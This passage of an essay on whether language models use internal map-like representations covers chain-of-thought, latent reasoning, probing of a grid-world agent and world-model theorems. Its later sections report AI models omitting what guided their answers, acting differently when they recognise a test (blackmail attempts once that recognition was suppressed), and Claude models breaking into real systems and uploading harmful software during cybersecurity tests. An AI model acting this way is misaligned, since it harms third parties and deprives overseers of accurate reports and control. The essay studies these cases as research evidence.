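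The counting experiment gives slight evidence of structural representation. When the model silently counted a line of 40 characters, the lens showed "forty" along with 39, 41 and 43. This suggests that the patterns for nearby numbers overlap, so their similarities may partly mirror the order of the numbers. However, the experiment does not show that the model uses this order. In the swap from the forties to the sixties, the researchers chose which numbers to pair, and the result would look the same if each number had an unrelated label.

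To show that "Texas" belongs to an internal map of the United States, researchers would have to change how the pattern for Texas relates to the patterns for other states, without changing which state it represents. If the model uses the map, its answers about which states lie west of Texas should change accordingly, but it should still give Austin as the capital.

### A map of its own making, or more text

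Models often write out intermediate steps before answering, and many are now trained to do so at length. Asked how to get from Ueno to the statue of Hachikō, a model might write that the statue is at Shibuya, that the Ginza Line links Ueno with Shibuya, and that the user should therefore take the Ginza Line. It is an open question whether the model then uses the written steps as a structure it has made or just has more text to continue.

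There is a straightforward case for counting the model's notes as a structure. A traveller who follows a map she sketched from memory is still using a map. The notes contain information that the user didn't supply, and each step can build on the one before. If they wrongly place the statue at Roppongi, the answer will probably be wrong too. Gurnee and colleagues allow that a model may compute with its workspace partly by writing tokens and reading them back.

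Once the model has written "Shibuya", however, the name is part of the input, so a later forward pass that uses it isn't supplying it internally. If someone had pasted the same notes into the prompt, the network could have processed them in the same way, and nobody would count that as decoupled use. Gładziejewski's account also concerns inner structures, and the notes are outside the network.

The first argument is right about the larger system made up of the network and its text, and the second is right about the network itself. The working test counts all the text so far as input, so a written step can't pass it, but the activity that produced the step might. For example, when the model is about to write the first word of "the statue is at Shibuya", "Shibuya" may already be active and shaping the sentence. Written reasoning is then a series of short silent steps, each of which ends by turning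 its result into input. Good written reasoning is therefore weak evidence of how much a model can represent silently.

Gurnee and colleagues found a direct sign of this trade-off. Suppressing the workspace hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. They conclude that the model had written down what it would otherwise have had to hold in the workspace.

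### Why long calculations need written steps

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence. Opus 4.5 could get from 21 to 42 to 49 within one pass, but a calculation with a thousand dependent steps would need more layers than any existing model has. If the model writes down a result, the next pass can start from it.

In 2024 Zhiyuan Li and colleagues made this precise in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They proved that a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only a restricted class of problems in one pass, a class that excludes many serial problems. For any circuit of T simple logic gates, however, some such transformer can compute the same function if it first writes T steps. They also trained small transformers on serial tasks, such as combining a long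 series of rearrangements, which is like following a ball under shuffled cups because each position depends on the last. Written steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in networks with few layers.

The theorem shows what written steps make possible, but a trained model may not use them that way. Even meaningless tokens can help. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau and colleagues, 2024) showed that transformers could learn to solve certain problems after producing a row of dots, though they couldn't solve them when answering immediately. Each dot gives the network another position at which to compute. The dots don't carry results forward as written numbers do, so they help only with work that the network can do in parallel. They also show that text before an answer need not be anything like a map.

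### Traces that are wrong, and answers that are right

A map guides action only if success depends on how well the map matches its target. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), by Kaya Stechly and colleagues, found that written reasoning can fail the same standard. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch to solve mazes. Each training example contained a record of a standard search algorithm exploring the maze, followed by the solution. Because the algorithm has exact rules, the researchers could check every step the models wrote.

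Models trained on correct records often produced invalid ones and still found the right path. The team then trained a model on records taken from different mazes, so the steps were unrelated to the problem. This model performed about as well as the one trained on correct records, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

The accuracy of the written search records explained little of these models' success, even though a record of a search through a maze resembles consulting a map as closely as any written reasoning does. The mismatched records are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model trained on irrelevant steps is likely to learn to ignore them. The invalid steps written by models trained on correct records are stronger evidence. However, these were small networks trained to imitate an algorithm, and a large model rewarded for correct answers may rely more on what it writes.

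Altering the written reasoning of large models gives mixed results. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then let the model finish. The answer often changed on some sets of questions but hardly ever on others. The written steps seem to guide the answer only when the model needs them.

### What models leave out

A written trace may also omit what guided the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. Among cases where the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

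Models can follow such a hint silently because it requires no calculation. Later in 2025, the evaluation group METR used hints that models could exploit only through a longer calculation. The models' written reasoning then nearly always showed them using the hint. Models are therefore much more likely to leave a hint out of their written reasoning when they can use it silently, and they can solve more problems silently as they improve.

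The Jacobian lens has since let researchers compare a model's silent activity with what it writes. Gurnee and colleagues describe a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic. Its reply ignored them and reported invented research progress instead. As the model read the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The researchers infer that the model omitted the results because it had recognised an attempt to manipulate it, but they didn't suppress those patterns to check whether the reply would change.

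They did intervene in another case. In a contrived scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could attempt blackmail, the model wrote in 71 percent of runs that it was probably being tested, and it never attempted blackmail. After they suppressed patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it mentioned a test in 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

The recognition appears to pass the working test, since the scenario doesn't state it and removing it changes what the model later decides. Nanda points out a simpler possibility, that suppression may just stop the model writing words like "test", and its later behaviour may differ because its reasoning no longer contains them. The silent pattern would then matter mainly by producing the text that guides the decision. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by removing the model's remarks about a test from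 its reasoning while leaving its earlier activity unchanged.

### Reasoning without words

Some models avoid this ambiguity because they don't write their intermediate steps in words. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced Coconut, a method in which the model uses its final vector as its next input, in place of a sampled token, for a set number of steps and then returns to producing words. Unlike a token, which represents only one word, a vector can represent several possibilities at once.

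Coconut starts with a small GPT-2 model that has learned to reason in writing and gradually replaces its written steps with vectors. On a logic task that required finding a route through a network of linked statements, it scored 97 percent, compared with about 78 percent for written reasoning. On school mathematics it scored 34 percent, below the 43 percent for written reasoning but twice the score for answering immediately.

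Finding routes through a graph is the closest that multistep reasoning has come to using something map-like. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Hanlin Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proved that a two-layer transformer can find out whether two points in a graph are connected by passing itself vectors. Each vector holds all the points reached so far, and each step adds their neighbours. The paper also found that a trained model learned to do something similar. The network operates on this set of points, which is neither in the text nor in the next token, and the answer depends on it. But the links between the points are all in the prompt, so the vector works more as a record of the points reached than as a map of how they connect.

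Whether these vectors pass the working test depends on what counts as input. They aren't text, so under a literal reading of the test their contents are internal, but the network processes them much as it processes a written word. It seems reasonable to treat them as internal, because no one outside the model supplies them or could easily have done so, and because brain activity also feeds back into itself. Some models, such as the one with 3.5 billion parameters that Jonas Geiping and colleagues described in 2025, run the same block of layers many times before producing each token. These models come even closer to the recurrent activity that Dehaene and Naccache find missing.

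It is less certain that the vectors of a trained Coconut model always carry steps of reasoning. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that disturbing them had little effect on the answers, while disturbing written steps had a much larger one, and that the models often relied on shortcuts in the data. Such vectors may sometimes work like the row of dots, giving the network room to compute without holding the results. Testing this will require changing particular contents, such as replacing one reachable point with another. That may be difficult, because the Jacobian lens detects patterns that correspond to words, and Nanda expects that extensive training in wordless reasoning could move a model's patterns away from these.

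## Language models acting through tools

A chatbot that recommends the Ginza Line gets no information about whether the line is running. A tool-using agent can check the timetable, find that the line is closed and book a seat on a bus. Both might use the same network, but the agent's outputs change things other than text, and some of its input comes from outside the conversation.

### The agent loop

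A program around the model makes this possible by repeating a few steps:

1. The program gives the model a text containing the task, the developer's instructions and a description of the available tools.
2. The model generates text as usual. It may reason in writing first, but it ends with a command in an agreed format, such as a request for departures from Ueno after nine o'clock.
3. The program detects the command and runs it.
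4. The program turns the result into tokens and appends them to the text. The result might be a timetable, an error message or a picture from a camera.
5. The model continues from the longer text, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit.

The network works the same way when a language model uses tools. A sampled word becomes part of the text, but a booking command can fail. The model may have predicted a confirmation and instead receive "service suspended", a message it didn't write and can use to try another route.

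The loop of tool calls and results therefore restores much of what Gładziejewski describes in people who use maps. The agent's outputs affect the world, the results can correct the agent, and its success depends on whether the train is running, regardless of what people have written about trains. Researchers can also compare what the agent does when it is in contact with the world and when it is not, as they do with animals.

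Tools can make an inner map less necessary. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. A programming agent that needs to know which files are in a folder can list them again each time instead of keeping track of them. An agent's success with tools may therefore be weaker evidence of an inner map than a correct answer from a model that can't look anything up.

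### An agent in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's actions with what they could read from its internal activity. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. It had to reach a goal square on a grid with walls. At each turn it received the whole grid as text, with one token per square, and chose to move up, down, left or right.

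The researchers used 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and ran the agent ten times on each. They found the optimal moves with a standard search algorithm. On the smallest grids, 97.3 percent of the agent's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7 percent on the largest. The agent made no mistakes on grids without inner walls, but in full mazes only 66.6 percent of its moves were optimal.

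They then changed the grids without changing their difficulty. Reflecting or rotating a grid, swapping its rows and columns, or exchanging the start and the goal made no significant difference. Keys, however, sometimes distracted the agent. When a locked door blocked the path, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. Without a door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the agent collected the key in 67 percent of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

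To look for an internal map, they trained a nonlinear probe on the activity just before the agent began to reason. Given this activity and the coordinates of a square, the probe had to identify what was there. It was right about roughly 70 percent of squares. On 11 by 11 grids it reached 75.7 percent, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe. The resulting map was blurred, usually marking the agent's and the goal's true squares but also several of their neighbours, and it was less reliable about walls. Even on the largest grids, the probe's best guesses for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from their true positions. After the agent had reasoned, the probe's accuracy dropped from 75 to 60 percent.

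Another decoder predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time before the agent reasoned and 66.5 percent afterwards, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Longer sequences were easier to decode before the agent reasoned than afterwards. Before reasoning, the decoder got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. But a path across a grid often continues in one direction for several squares, so a decoder that had learned this tendency could beat guessing without reading a plan.

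### Did the agent follow its internal map?

If the agent relied on the decoded map, its moves should make sense on that map, even where the map is wrong. On average, 82.5 percent of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Among the moves that were poor on the real grid, 57.9 percent were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the agent's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and that the agent was still pursuing the goal.

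| Density of walls | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Poor moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open) | 100.0% | 94.6% | – |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

However, the real grid usually fitted the agent's moves better than the decoded map did. We would expect the opposite if the agent were following the decoded map, errors included. The researchers reply that they had reduced a blurred map to one square for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps fitted the moves better than the real grid. But allowing more squares also gives each move more chances to count as optimal.

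Chance may also explain part of the 57.9 percent. If the goal is up and to the right in a nearly open grid, both "up" and "right" are optimal, whereas a maze usually leaves only one good move. A wrong map will therefore match a poor move by chance more often in open grids, which is where the match was best. Comparing the poor moves with maps decoded from unrelated positions would show how much of the match is due to chance.

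In preliminary interventions, the researchers copied activity into the model from a version of the grid in which they had moved the agent or the goal. This changed the agent's choices only when they replaced the activity at every layer at once, either at the grid's tokens or at the last token before the answer. Replacing everything at the grid's tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, and replacing everything just before the answer may only transfer a move the network has already chosen. Changing a single layer at the kind of token where the probes had read the map had no effect. The study therefore doesn't establish that the agent used the decoded map, and the researchers call the causal link an open challenge.

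The positions of the agent and the goal also fail the first part of the working test for decoupled use, because the input contains both at every turn. The later moves in a plan are better candidates, since they are in neither the input nor the next output. To find out whether they pass, researchers would have to change a later move in the network's activity and see whether the agent's next move changes to suit it.

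Arghal and colleagues also tried hiding each square until the agent came close enough to see it. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, then a frontier model, made the same mistakes except for walking into walls. Arghal and colleagues set this version aside because they couldn't tell whether the models lacked the ability to reach the goal or weren't pursuing it. But this version would be a better test of decoupled use, because a good move depends on what might lie in squares the agent hasn't seen.

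### Starting from behaviour

The grid-world researchers hold that observing behaviour isn't enough to identify an agent's goals. In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede argue that studying a network's internal activity isn't enough either, and that researchers should start from behaviour in many contexts.

They borrow an example from a neuroscience article that Krakauer co-wrote. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in the electric field they produce. Researchers had studied how the fish responded to signals spread widely across the field. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that such signals mostly come from other fish communicating, while prey produces a much narrower signal. Tests with narrow signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed.

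Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as a language model's environment. They suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation remains in its context. The grid-world study varied the puzzles widely but kept most of these conditions fixed. Researchers could describe the same grid in sentences, or remove it from the text after the first turn, and check whether the probe still worked and the agent could still navigate.

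Their argument concerns beliefs, desires and intentions, so it doesn't rule out a structure that works as a map without being a belief. Behaviour also can't settle every question about internal structure. The Manhattan network's wrong turns looked like evidence of a bad map until researchers found an accurate map inside the network. Their advice is most useful as a requirement that any claim about a model's internals be falsifiable and predict some behaviour. The decoded maps did predict, with mixed success, which poor moves the agent would make.

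### A theorem about capable agents

Under certain conditions, an agent's behaviour is enough to prove that it contains a model of its environment. This is what Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved. "World model" is an ambiguous term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of

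P(s′ | s, a),

the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Othello-GPT's board is not a world model in this sense, because it records the current position without predicting what a move would do.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. What happens next depends only on the current state and the action, and the probabilities never change. For every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

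The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals that can't both be achieved. Suppose that a lift comes 70 percent of the time when a robot presses the button. A researcher tells the robot to press it 100 times and achieve one of two results: the lift comes at most r times, or more than r times. The robot's first action has to show which result it is aiming for. A competent robot will aim for "more than 50" if r is 50, and "at most 90" if r is 90. An ideal robot switches when r reaches 70, so the researcher learns that the probability is about 0.7 without looking inside the robot or watching the lift. The researcher can find the probabilities for every other state and action by offering similar choices.

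A less reliable agent may switch at a slightly different point. The theorem limits the resulting error:

error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where P is the true probability. If P is 0.7 and the agent never does worse than the best possible agent, the error is at most about 0.20 when n is 11 and about 0.065 when n is 101. An agent that can achieve longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model. By contrast, an agent that pursues only immediate results can be optimal even if its behaviour reveals nothing about these probabilities.

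The method's assumptions are strict, but it can work when an agent violates them. In a simulated world with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities from agents that failed completely at some goals, with low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything, and proves that less general agents already contain enough information.

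The theorem doesn't establish the action-guidance condition, although the two sound similar because better agents must contain more accurate models. The condition concerns an inner structure, which the theorem doesn't provide. Someone with enough patience could reconstruct much of Tokyo's rail network from a printed table of the best routes between stations. But nothing in the table has the layout of the network, and a traveller who follows one of its routes isn't using a map. An agent whose behaviour came from such a table could satisfy the theorem.

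Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A real agent couldn't store a table for every possible goal, so it is plausible that an agent competent at many goals has a more compact internal model. We would still have to examine its internals to find out whether it does.

They also think that using intervention experiments to prove that an agent has a causal model of the world risks circular reasoning, because expecting the agent to behave sensibly after someone edits its internal picture already assumes that it has such a model. This objection would be serious if experimenters assumed the sensible behaviour, but the Othello-GPT experimenters measured it, and their edits could have failed, as the single-layer edits did in the grid world.

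### Acting on a mistaken picture

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data in a fictional scenario and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open.

In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. If so, their actions would have fit their representation of the situation, but the representation was wrong. The company later withdrew this explanation as too strong. To test it, researchers edited what the models had read or written before certain points in three of the incidents, restarted the models from those points, and checked whether their actions changed.

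The explanation fits the behaviour of an internal research model fairly well. The model had stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. When the researchers restarted it from that point, it stopped the attack in 5.5 percent of runs, but in none if they had replaced the name with a fictitious one. It always stopped if they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never if the statement described a simulation.

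Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real, but assumed that the target was part of the exercise. When given further evidence that the company existed, the model acted against the company's site in 67 percent of runs, compared with 69 percent without that evidence. A notice saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 percent, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's mistake about permission therefore affected its actions more than any mistake about what was real.

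Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings simulated as it uploaded harmful software to a public repository. When it was about to commit to this plan, stronger evidence that the system was real raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. It still acted outside its test environment in about 45 percent of runs, much as before, so what it wrote about its surroundings was evidently a poor guide to what it would do. Only an explicit statement that it was dealing with the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by the original route in every run.

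Friedman and Duede discuss the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance, which may help here. To accept something is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of its commands one at a time, they judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real at only about 1 percent of steps. The model was also twice as likely to admit possible harm when the researchers presented their question as a private note. These findings suggest that it accepted "this is a simulation" for the purpose of finishing its task. Anthropic describes the model's reasoning as biased but found no evidence that the model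 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

The incident also shows that a model can get feedback from its actions and still not correct its errors. The results of the model's commands contained plenty of evidence against its stated view, but it explained most of this away or ignored it. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when it had just read a reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch, but only 40 percent of the time when three more turns had followed the reminder.

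All of these experiments changed text, so they don't show what inside the network encoded the mistaken picture. Anthropic also used a tool that describes internal activity in sentences. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The descriptions can contain fabrications, and Anthropic considers the result only weakly suggestive. Anthropic doesn't list interventions on internal activity among its methods, but they may be possible, since Gurnee and colleagues had already suppressed related patterns in their blackmail scenario.

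Reports on newer models have the same gap. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, discusses tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts, internal readouts appeared to connect the model's recognition that it was being tested with a concrete choice. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this recognition changes the model's behaviour. An intervention could provide that estimate, but it would concern only the idea "this is a test", and an idea can guide action without being part of anything like a map.

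### A robot that sorts rubbish

Robots make the effects of a model's outputs easier to see. In September 2025 Google DeepMind introduced a robot system built on its Gemini models, which process images as well as text. One model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, plans in words, can use tools such as web search, and passes instructions to a second model, Gemini Robotics 1.5. The second model combines the instructions with camera images to control the robot's movements. When someone asks the system to sort rubbish by the local rules, it looks up the rules, chooses a bin for each object and puts the object in it.

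The robot's success depends on where the bins are, and its cameras can show when it has missed. But if the bins stay in view, the robot may only be steering towards what it sees, like the moth flying towards a lamp. Its success rate won't distinguish this from using an internal layout of the room.

Researchers could put a screen in front of one bin after the robot has seen it. If the robot still reached the bin, they could look for internal activity that encodes the bin's position and alter it to encode a position further left. If the arm then moved further left, that would be good evidence that the system uses an internal record of where the bin is. The decoupling would still be partial, because the cameras would still show the arm and the rest of the room.

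### Processing between tasks

Agents can also process information when no user has asked for anything. For example, a developer can schedule an agent to reread its notes overnight, merge duplicates and work out what it may need the next day. *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), by Kevin Lin and colleagues, tested a simple version of this. Models received the background to a maths problem without the question and rewrote it, adding inferences that might be useful. When the question arrived, they answered it from the rewritten notes and needed only about a fifth as much computation at that stage to reach the same accuracy. The benefit was greater when the question was easier to predict from the background.

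The processing an agent does while disconnected from the software it works on may be the closest current systems come to an informative kind of complete decoupling. An agent that works on a company's software all day is in contact with that software, unlike a chatbot giving directions across Tokyo, which has no contact with the city. If developers cut the agent's connection at night, anything it then works out about the software must come from what it has retained, just as the activity of a resting rat's place cells draws on what the rat has retained.

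The agent has kept mostly written notes, and the general knowledge in its weights. The network and the notes together resemble the man in a European flat with his map of Tokyo. But the notes, like written reasoning, are part of the network's input. For the network itself to pass the working test, it would have to work with something the notes don't contain.

Suppose the notes record that the booking page uses the payment module and that the payment module uses a table of exchange rates, but not that the booking page therefore depends on the table. While the agent is disconnected, it reads that someone plans to change the table, and activity for "booking page" appears before it has written those words. Researchers could replace this activity with activity for "refunds page", then reconnect the agent in the morning and see which page it checks first. If it checks the refunds page first, a dependency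 it worked out offline has guided its actions on the real software. The effect would have to pass through whatever the agent wrote down overnight, since its internal activity would normally be gone by morning.
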